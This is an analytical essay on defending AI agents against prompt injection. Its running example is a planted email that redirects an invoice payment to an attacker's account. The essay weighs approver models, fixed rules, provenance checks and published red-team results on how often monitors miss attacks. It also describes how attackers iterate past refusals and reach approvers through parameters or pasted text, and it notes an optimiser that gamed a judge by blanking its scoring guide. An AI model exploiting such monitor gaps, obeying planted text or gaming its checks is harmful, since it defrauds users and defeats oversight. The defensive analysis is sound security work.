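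Whether an action can be undone is also a good guide to whether a person should approve it. Parallax saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it, so the user can restore the file if the checks wrongly allow a deletion. By default, it keeps up to 100 copies for at most 30 days. Parallax can't recall an email or a payment, and Fokou recommends rules that require human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Chrome asks the user to confirm much the same actions.

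Requiring a person's approval based on whether an action can be reversed has an advantage over asking a model how suspicious the action looks, because an attacker's email can make a bank transfer seem routine but can't make it reversible. Code can recognise the payment tool, read the amount and compare the account with the register to decide whether a person must approve.

For Hartwell Paper, code could permit monthly payments to the registered account up to a set limit, and a model could refuse any of them. Larger payments and changes to the register would go to the bookkeeper.

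### Giving the reviewer less authority

The strongest statement of this view comes from work on improving prompts automatically, where no attacker is involved. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one model rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. A language model often assigns the score. Wahi argues that such a judge's verdict should be advisory, so its approval can't override a failed mechanical check.

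In his design, a proposed change p takes effect only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

Here M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the reviewing model approves it. This M is different from the earlier M, which stood for a model's approvals. After the change takes effect, code measures the system's performance and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. Wahi also separates the roles so that no component both proposes and applies a change.

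He keeps the reviewing model because no mechanical check can do its job, for example judging whether a new instruction states a general lesson or only fits a test case. A model that approves agent actions can similarly compare an unusual payment with what the user seems to have meant.

One of his failures is also a warning about fixed checks. The optimising model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, which made the judge's answers unreadable. Ordinary testing code then silently gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. This happened to lower the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step, which was also ordinary code, chose the useless guide.

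Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested experimentally how much authority a reviewer should have. An agent chose one of seven options, under instructions first to satisfy a protected constraint and then to find the best remaining option. A reviewing model with the same information recommended an option. Ali compared two rules for using its recommendation:

- Under broad override, any readable recommendation replaced the agent's choice.
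- Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer correctly documented that the agent's choice broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it. Code checked the reviewer's figures against the task data.

He tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. On 96 policy tasks where the agent started with the correct choice, broad override made the choice wrong in 85 with each model. The evidence gate made none wrong, by design, because a correct choice breaks no constraint.

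The gate also blocked useful corrections. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the agent sometimes made a choice that satisfied the constraints but wasn't the best available. In these cases, broad override ended with the best option more often than the gate did, by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral.

Ali then let the reviewer choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated once in 288 reviews. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a related pattern in fact-checking. Four models often chose "supported" or "refuted" for claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, although "conflicting" was an available answer. A designer who wants a person to see doubtful payments should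 probably have code send them to that person rather than rely on the model to escalate them.

Ali's experiments involved no prompt injection, and his reviewers could substitute a different decision, whereas the approver discussed here can only refuse. The experiments are still useful evidence that a reviewer's ability and its authority should be considered separately. A gate like his might also limit false blocks by requiring the model to support each refusal with a fact that code can check. But the model could then no longer stop a payment on a well-founded suspicion it can't prove, which is much of the reason for using a model there.

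### What a power to refuse costs

When every check must approve an action, each additional check can block harmless work. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

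Each review also takes time. In Parallax, the trained classifier and the language model each had a median delay of about two seconds, although Fokou expects to make the classifier much faster. At two seconds each, 300 reviews would add ten minutes to a task. The agent also depends on the reviewer being available. If Claude Code sends an action to Anthropic's server and gets no verdict, it denies the action. This is safe, but the agent can't do much until service returns.

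An attacker can also exploit the power to refuse. Planted text that makes the model reject every payment could leave Hartwell Paper unpaid for weeks. The company that owes the payment would still have its money, but delay can be more serious when an agent is trying to cancel a stolen password. Codex limits repeated refusals, so such text could end the agent's turn after three.

A person can reduce this harm by overruling the model within limits that code enforces. A payment would then run if

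the rule permits it AND (the model approves OR a person approves)

If an attacker makes the model approve everything, the rule still blocks the account ending in 7734. An attack that makes the model refuse everything gives the bookkeeper more payments to review, but the supplier can still be paid. Such an attack could produce enough requests to cause the fatigue seen in Anthropic's testers, so Parallax limits how many reach a person.

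## Does the approver share the agent's exposure to attacker text?

A proposal is partly the work of whoever wrote the text that the agent read. Let u be the user's request, x the untrusted content and A the agent. The proposal is then

a = A(u, x)

For the October invoice, u is "Pay the October invoice", x is the email with the planted text, and a is pay("Hartwell Paper", 4200, "…7734"). The attacker wrote part of x and so has some control over a. Whether an approver is in a better position than the agent depends on what it receives:

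- g(u, x, a) is a model that receives the request, the email and the proposal, as Codex's reviewer can.
- g(u, a) is a model that receives the request and the proposal but not the email, as Claude Code's classifier does.
- r(u, s, a) is a fixed rule that also consults trusted records s, such as the supplier register.

All three verdicts depend partly on the email x, because the proposal a does. The approvers differ in the set of proposals they would allow for a given request. With g(u, a), that set is the same whatever the email contains, so the attacker can steer the agent towards a proposal in the set but can't add one to it. The rule's set doesn't depend on the email either, and it is much smaller, since the register leaves only the account ending in 1180. With g(u, x, a), the set does depend on the email, so an attacker can get a refused transfer approved by wording the email better.

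### Two Octobers with the same inputs

A set that the attacker can't change may still contain the attacker's transfer. Imagine two versions of October. In one, Hartwell Paper really has moved to the account ending in 7734 and has written to say so. In the other, an attacker planted that number. The user types the same request in both, and the agent proposes the same transfer, so g(u, a) receives identical inputs. If it approves with probability p, it lets the attack through with probability p and blocks the honest payment with probability 1 − p:

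miss rate + false block rate = p + (1 − p) = 1

A more capable model can't lower this sum because its input is the same in both cases, so it can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

Showing the approving model the email helps only if the attacker's email differs from a genuine notice. It may have an odd sender or clumsy wording, which a good model might notice. But the attacker decides how closely to imitate a genuine notice, and can also include text meant for the approving model.

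The register is also the same in both Octobers, so the rule blocks both payments. Wrongly blocking a payment is the easier mistake to repair, since the money is still in the bank and someone can call the number on file.

### A second reader of the same email

Running the approver as a separate model call, even on another company's model, doesn't change where the facts come from. If the agent and the reviewer both get account number 7734 from the email, the reviewer's agreement confirms only that the email contains that number, not that the number is correct. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of 45 studies that judge models are also targets of manipulation.

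A different model may still resist planted text better than the agent does. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on keeping customers' data separate when agents use shared tools, reports large differences between models. Given the same blatant injections, Claude refused in all 26 cases and the current GPT-5.6 models refused in all 30. Earlier GPT configurations complied in 18 of 36 cases, and Gemini configurations in 27 of 36. A company could therefore change its failure rate by switching models, without editing its code.

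The same tests included a pretext that looked like an ordinary business request. Some models declined it, but in all 26 cases where a model went ahead, the system served the request because its interface allowed it. *The Stochastic Deputy* concludes that a detector can't turn an ambiguous request into trustworthy authority. The October transfer is this kind of request, so even a model that is excellent at spotting blatant injections might have no grounds for preferring 1180 to 7734.

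### What four approvers can know about the transfer

| Approver | What it receives | How the attacker's text reaches it | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full transcript | The request, the email, the agent's messages and the call | Directly, and through the agent's messages | Whether the email's bank details are genuine |
| Model with user messages and calls | "Pay the October invoice" and the call | Through the call's arguments | Where 7734 came from, or that an email announced new details |
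| Check on provenance labels | The call, with a label for the origin of each argument | Through the value, while code sets the label | Whether a number from an untrusted source happens to be right |
| Rule with the supplier register | The call and the account on file | Through the value | Whether the supplier has changed banks since the last update |

The model that sees only user messages and tool calls is well protected from the email, but it lacks much of the information needed to judge the payment. Giving it the full transcript provides more of that information but also exposes it to any attacker text in the email.

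### Why Anthropic withholds the email

Anthropic calls removing tool results its main defence against prompt injection at the classifier stage, and argues that the classifier rarely needs them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never sees the file, but the upload is unacceptable whatever prompted it, and the user never asked for it. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own prose from the classifier, since the agent might claim that the user "implicitly approved" a step.

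The password example supports withholding the email from the approver because the action looks wrong by itself. The argument is much weaker for a supplier payment, which doesn't look wrong by itself.

Anthropic chose to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after testing two alternatives. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overeager actions. Anthropic guesses that a short transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own account of events. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

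This comparison is only indirect evidence about attackers, because overeager actions come from an agent that is trying to help. The published results also cover just 52 of these actions, and Anthropic doesn't give figures for the alternatives. Still, the results suggest that more context can make a reviewer worse even when nobody is attacking it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the design loses information about provenance in exchange for robustness against injection. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. This exchange seems reasonable for a cancelled computing job, but whether the October transfer is legitimate depends on where one value came from, and the classifier doesn't receive that information.

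The agent's reasoning might also have helped here, since the agent could have noted in it that the supplier's bank details had changed. Anthropic points out that monitoring a model's reasoning complements checking its actions, because each can catch what the other misses. A company could let a separate model read both the email and the reasoning if that model could refuse payments but not approve them.

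### What still gets through

An approver that never receives the email can still receive the attacker's words, for example through the proposal's parameters. An account-number field accepts a short string of digits, which leaves little room for persuasive text. A payment reference leaves more, and a script or email body can run to many paragraphs. Narrow parameter formats therefore protect a model approver as well as the payment system.

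Attacker text can also arrive in user messages, because people often paste emails, error logs and web pages into their requests. If the user pastes Hartwell Paper's email and adds "please pay this", the planted account number becomes part of a user message. The classifier could then reasonably conclude that the user had named the account. In the notation above, part of x has become part of u. To prevent this, code that labels data would have to distinguish typed from pasted text, and even a careful user may not notice everything they pasted.

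The instructions an approver receives alongside the user's messages can also contain attacker text. For example, Claude Code's classifier receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which may have several authors on a shared project.

### PROVISO: a learned decision based on origin

A model can also receive the email with its origin marked. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example nearly identical to the October case. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice gives the amount but also contains an instruction to pay account C. PROVISO sorts everything available before the payment into trusted observations K, which come from the user and the deployment, and external observations G, which the agent read while working. Anything the agent writes after reading G also counts as external.

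K must authorize the operation and its target, but the other arguments may come from K or G. The invoice may therefore supply the amount but not the recipient, so PROVISO rejects the payment to C.

The user named account B in that example but named no account in October, so K has to include the supplier register. Otherwise, the rule would refuse the genuine account as well as the attacker's.

PROVISO is also a small trained network, not code that applies the rule. It receives both kinds of text, tagged by role, and learns from past outcomes which action to choose. It compares the proposal with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of completing the task. This addresses a weakness of ordinary guards, which treat blocking as if it had no downside. In the example, PROVISO could pay account B instead of leaving the invoice unpaid.

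On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of attacked runs with PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under attack. With SecAlign, a defence that trains the agent's own model, 3.46% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.4% of its tasks. But in this test PROVISO received the external text untagged, mixed into the records of the two candidate runs, so the result is weak evidence of how much separating K from G contributed. PROVISO also ran both candidates in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which a company can't do with a live bank transfer.

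Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed against PROVISO, and they recommend using it in addition to permission controls and human confirmation of irreversible actions. This recommendation seems right, because the tags give the network the origin of each text but don't force it to follow the rule.

### When the agent and the approver fail together

People often justify a second check by multiplying error rates. Suppose planted text takes control of the agent in 10% of attempts, and the approver would accept the attacker's proposal in 5%. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of attempts.

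If they are correlated, the formula has a second term. With failure rates p and q and correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For p = 0.10, q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, this gives

0.005 + 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.0475) = 0.005 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%, five times the figure for independent failures.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of captured agents' proposals that the approver lets through |
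|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these rates) | 5% | 50% |

The last column matters most, because harm requires a captured agent. At a correlation of 0.3, an approver with a nominal miss rate of 5% misses a quarter of the proposals it is meant to stop. A company should therefore test its approver on proposals from agents that planted text has captured.

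The approver's errors are likely to correlate somewhat with the agent's, because text that persuades one model may persuade another that reads it, models learn from similar data, and some cases are inherently hard to judge.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agent actions fail together. The tests used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. For two of the pairs, the results were:

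| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In these figures, a judge's request for human review counts as a catch. Under a stricter count, where such a request doesn't stop the action, the median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.014 between the rules and a judge.

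Yang converts joint failures into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P(both fail) / ln √(pq)

In the example with the 10% and 5% failure rates, a correlation of 0.3 makes two layers worth about 1.4 independent layers. Under the strict count, pairs of judges in Yang's tests were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges were worth about 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference.

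A check's accuracy when used alone was also a poor guide to what it added to other checks. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20% under the strict count. But it caught nothing that three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the additional cases it covered.

The judges in these tests received only the text of the action, so the correlation arose without a shared email. It may arise largely because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method, but treats the true share as unidentifiable. A shared source of hostile text could plausibly raise the correlation further, but these tests don't measure that.

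The results also don't show that a few rules and a model are enough. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set drawn from areas they weren't written for. Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent, and nobody in the tests designed actions to evade both.

### Would a more different model help?

Evidence from other tasks also gives little reason to rely on an approver from a different vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when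 they had different developers and architectures.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself because it marked an error as correct whenever it would have made the same error. Similarly, an approver that misreads an email the same way the agent does could approve the resulting action. The analogy is loose, though, because an approver only chooses whether to allow or block an action. The approver's usefulness depends on whether it errs on the same cases as the agent, which agreement on a wrong answer doesn't directly measure.

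*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the errors they shared. The paper describes this comparison, which covered only 46 questions, as exploratory.

A better way to choose a reviewer may be to measure how differently it behaves from the agent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the written answers of 38 models to estimate how much structure each pair shared. They then measured how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their chance-corrected score for shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not show this pattern on their own. So some pairs of models are more independent than others, but even the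 most different pairs in this study failed together more often than chance would predict.

Adding many models has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Letting any one of the 15 refuse an action would work better than a vote, because one correct judgment would be enough to stop a bad action, but it would also block many more legitimate ones. Even then, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Independent models would all be wrong on only 0.003%, even if each got half the questions wrong.

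### A grant is an endorsement

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating data as more trustworthy than something that influenced it. Approving the October transfer is an endorsement in this sense, because the email influenced the transfer and nobody would trust the email's author with the company's bank account. After approval, the bank carries out the transfer with the company's full authority.

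A related principle comes from research on how programs release secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001) helped begin this work with *Robust Declassification*. As Cecchetti and colleagues describe this work, an attacker should not be able to influence either the data a program releases or the decision to release it. Otherwise, the attacker could use a legitimate release to extract other secrets.

This applies to endorsement only in part, because if no untrusted source had influenced the account number, there would be nothing to endorse. The part about the decision still holds: whoever supplies a value should not also supply the reasons for accepting it. A bookkeeper who calls the phone number on file follows this principle, but a model that reads the email and approves the new account breaks it, because the email contains both the account number and the explanation for the change.

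*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) represents endorsement as a form of attacker control. It also analyses checked endorsement, in which a program accepts a value only if a test succeeds. Comparing the proposed account with the register is such a test. The attacker may still influence when the agent tries to pay, but cannot influence which account passes.

Cecchetti and colleagues add the condition that a program should not endorse information that its supposed provider could not have seen. Their example is a password checker that treats a stranger's guess as trusted before comparing it with the real password. Faulty code could pass in the stored password as the "guess", and the stranger would get in without knowing the password. Earlier systems for checking information flow accepted such a program.

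An agent could make a similar mistake with a payment's reference line if planted text gets it to copy confidential information there. An approver who assumes the supplier wrote the line would be approving information the supplier never had, and the payment would disclose it. A policy that accepts an untrusted reference because it can do little harm should therefore also require a check that the reference contains nothing private.

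### PerMIT: a proof that depends on the gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds endorsement into agents' long-term memory. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can store planted text and act on it weeks later. In PerMIT, the planning model receives untrusted memories only as handles, much as the planner in FIDES receives only the names of variables. Content must pass a confirmation gate before the planning model can read it or a sensitive tool can use it. The gate displays the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source.

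Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design, and they checked the core for a single user with the proof software Lean 4:

- **Action Integrity:** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either a value that the user typed or one that the gate approved, character for character, for that tool.
- **Reasoning Integrity:** Take two runs with the same user inputs and the same random choices but different untrusted content. If everything that the gate displayed and decided is the same in both, the agent behaves the same way in both.

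In symbols, with DT for the full record of displays and decisions and Beh for the agent's behaviour, the second theorem is

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. This holds for any planning model that works through the interface.

In both theorems, anything the gate approves counts as trusted. The gate can be a person, a language model or both, and the proof doesn't depend on how well the gate judges. In the invoice case, the gate would display the account ending in 7734, the request to pay the October invoice and the email as the source. If the approver accepts, Action Integrity still holds even though the attacker gets the money.

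A mistaken approval would also remain in force, because an approval in PerMIT covers an exact value for a particular tool, with no limit on the task, the time or the other arguments. The agent could pay the same account in November without asking again. Approvals that expire and cover only one payment avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues tested different occupants of the gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email waits in memory until a later session. They used four models as the agent:

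| Who decides at the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since the gate accepts everything | 0% to 10% | None |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 9% to 14% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0% | 17% to 26% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0% | 8% to 32% |

Even with a gate that accepted everything, no attack succeeded against two of the four agents, and only 10% succeeded against the others. The gate's decision can therefore have mattered for few attacks, so the zeros are weak evidence of how these models would handle a convincing bank account number. Jiang and colleagues leave open the question of attacks that adapt to a live model in the gate.

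They also found that the code for another defence in the benchmark didn't match its policy, which was to block outgoing email once the agent had read untrusted content. The search tool recorded that the session was untrusted, but the check on outgoing email used a different record that hadn't been updated. As a result, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in two configurations.

PerMIT also lets users share approvals. In the main experiments, an entry that collects ten approvals for a tool becomes available to everyone without further confirmation. In simulations, correlated failures among reviewers made a poisoned entry more likely to gain general acceptance and a harmless one more likely to be thrown out. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users. In their trial with up to 90 agents, however, each community used a single model family to explore tasks, verify what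 it learned and review shared entries. None of the 12 planted entries gained general acceptance, but a blind spot in that family could have led reviewers to give one all ten approvals.

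## What do measured miss rates say about a determined attacker?

A determined attacker can change a failed attempt and try again. Most published miss rates come from a list of attempts fixed before the test began, so they don't directly measure how often such an attacker would succeed. The best evidence on the commercial approvers comes from two outside firms, Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research, which worked with Anthropic in 2026.

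### Seventy-two scenarios, ten runs each

Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on July 17, 2026. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not received, and ran each one 10 times. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for credentials. Anthropic, which commissioned the work, reports these success rates:

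| Agent's model | No approver | Model approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (none of 720 attempts on any of them) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% with full access | 5.83% with Auto-review |

We can't tell from the Claude figures how much the classifier helped, because the agents' own models almost never followed the planted instructions and left it almost nothing to stop. An average of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, assuming it covers the same three models. If auto mode had no effect, a second set of 2,160 independent attempts would still have had about a 14% chance of producing no successes.

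Auto mode had more successful attacks to prevent in another test. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes 129 browser scenarios in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, with 10 attempts at each. Against the older Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode, a drop from about 406 successes to one. Auto mode in this test included both the probe that scans incoming text and the classifier that judges actions. The unprotected runs had neither, so how much the classifier contributed to the drop is unknown. But the two together clearly can protect an agent that often follows planted instructions.

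For Codex, 137 of 720 attack attempts succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, so about 31% as many succeeded. Given sampling error, the true share could be between 22% and 43%, or outside that range if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. The reviewer missed only 0.7% of OpenAI's own synthetic injections.

These two percentages measure different things. The reviewer receives only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some of the 42 harmful actions may never have reached it. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own simple tools, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. The 0.7% that Trębacz and colleagues report also leaves out financial fraud and phishing. So 31% isn't Auto-review's miss rate, but it is closer to what a user cares about, since the user loses the same money whether the reviewer approved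 the action or never received it.

Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and it acknowledges that a newer version of Auto-review could change the results. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison. They were therefore not tailored to any system in the table, and they were new to every model tested. If Anthropic had already fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models, choosing it as the target would favour Claude.

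Attack success rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, about a fifth of the rate that Trajectory Labs measured with full access.

### What zero in 720 rules out

If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

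(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 720, this gives p ≈ 0.4%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't reliably distinguish 0.4% from zero.

This calculation treats the ten runs of each scenario as independent evidence, which they may not be. If a model reacts to a given planted text the same way nearly every time, the nine repeats add almost nothing, and the test effectively has 72 observations instead of 720. The upper bound is then about 4%, so the attack could work in as many as one in 25 similar scenarios. An attacker who found one of those could use it repeatedly.

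Even at the lower bound of 0.4% per attempt, a company that received a hundred hostile invoices would have about a 34% chance of losing money at least once. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic saying, before the results came out, that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". A clean record on 72 scenarios is good evidence about similar attacks but much weaker evidence about all attacks.

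### The approver's share of the defence

Trajectory Labs measured the success rate of whole attacks, which fail if either the agent or the approver resists. If planted text hardly ever hijacks the agent, that rate is very low no matter how often the approver would miss a harmful proposal. A company that later pairs the same approver with a more easily hijacked agent could see attacks succeed more often than it expected.

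Apollo Research came closer to measuring the classifier's own miss rate. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to judge dangerous actions whether or not a current Claude model would have proposed them. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

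On these unseen attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier therefore also improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't worked from, though including the ones it had worked from probably makes the 7% slightly too low. If the miss rate on the unseen set had also started at 12%, the changes would have reduced it to about 7.8%.

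Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. That warning is fair for ordinary use, but an attacker also looks for weak points and can keep looking after the test has ended. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be misleading about how often a determined attacker gets through.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates and concentrates on lessons for people who build such monitors. One lesson is that they must decide whether a monitor should step in when a risky change first appears or only when somebody runs or publishes it, which partly determines what counts as a miss. Apollo also raises the familiar trade-off over how much context a monitor should receive.

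### How attempts add up

If each attempt gets past the approver with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 7%, the chances grow quickly:

| Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 77% |

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row, so planted text may have only about a 20% chance of succeeding in one attended session. But the attacker can send another email and wait for the next session.

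Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose 7% of attacks always work and the other 93% never do. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen attack twenty times still has a 7% chance of success. More generally, if qᵢ is the success rate on scenario i and q̄ is the average, then

average of [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − q̄)ⁿ

Variation between scenarios therefore makes repetition less productive than the simple formula predicts. Anthropic's system card includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and several partners, with 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios, that shows the effect:

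| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

The gap is larger in another of the card's tests, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would almost certainly have produced a success in every scenario. Against Opus 5, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, or 4 with the probe switched on. The scenario count is more worrying than the attempt rate when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Both of these tests measured how often planted text took control of the agent, with no approver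 involved.

VentureBeat describes older tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt. Here too, the measured rate was lower than independence would predict, but it still reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

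A lack of independence between attempts can also help the attacker. In the example where 7% of attacks always work, someone who tries twenty different attacks again has a 77% chance of at least one success, and someone who learns which ones work succeeds on the first attempt from then on. An attacker who can see refusals can learn from those too. A fixed test set doesn't include any of this learning.

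### Guardrails and rules on two real models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compares several of the competing defences on the same tests, using an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools, and scores each defence by what the tools actually did. Some of the results come from real language models and others from simulations, so the two should be considered separately.

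The real runs used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each defence and model. Three of the defences were guardrails, which try to keep the agent from obeying planted text: a warning in its prompt, the warning plus marks on untrusted text, and the marks plus a detector, for which the researchers prompted the same model to act as a classifier. Four were monitors made of rules:

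- a list of permitted tools,
- simple ("naive") checks on the tools' arguments,
- hardened checks, written to resist different ways of expressing the same argument,
- permissions limited to the user's task, with a rule on where confidential data may go.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
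| Warning and marked text | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and detector | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-limited permissions | 1% | 8% |
| Task-limited permissions, marked text and detector | 0% | 0% |

With task-limited permissions in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes. The permissions blocked nearly all of these proposals but did not make the models any less likely to produce them.

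The 8% average in the last column hides a large difference between tasks. All 12 successes came from a single task, where the planted text got the agent to write a false status report. The rules allowed the agent to write a report because the user had asked for one. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly across the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so the attack worked every time in that task and never in the others. More attempts at the other tasks would not have helped the attacker.

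Part of this success comes from the set-up. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the task-limited permissions match the list of authorised actions that the scoring program used, so the permissions could hardly fail on the cases they covered. A real company would have to write its rules without such a list.

The detector did very well on the 7B model, which is evidence that some model-based defences can work. It evidently acted on the incoming text, since the agent stopped proposing the attacker's actions. That makes it more like Anthropic's probe than an approver. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and none was designed to get past the detector. The detector was also less reliable with the 1.5B model. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that an attacker who made ten independent attempts with the most effective style of attack would succeed 38% of the time against the detector and 91%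 of the time against the prompt warning.

In a separate measurement on the 1.5B model, one style of planted instruction worked 50% of the time and another only 4%, and repeated attempts were nearly independent. An attacker who knew the better style would succeed at least once in three attempts about 86% of the time. Knowing which style to use was therefore a large advantage in this test, but the test covered one very small model on one type of task, so it doesn't establish how attempts add up against Claude or GPT.

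### What the simulations assume

In the simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the language model with a formula for how often it obeys. An attacker with up to 25 attempts then defeated every guardrail 100% of the time, while the task-limited permissions allowed no severe action. The 100% figure depends on the assumption that guardrails get weaker with each attempt. In the real runs, the detector did not show this weakening, and the 1.5B model's obedience did not fit the assumed formula.

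The gap between naive and hardened rules is better supported, because the researchers ran the actual checking code on 33 harmful variants of tool calls. The naive checks would have admitted 18, the hardened checks 6, and the task-limited permissions 1. In the simulation, an attacker who tried many variants succeeded 84.6% of the time against the naive checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones.

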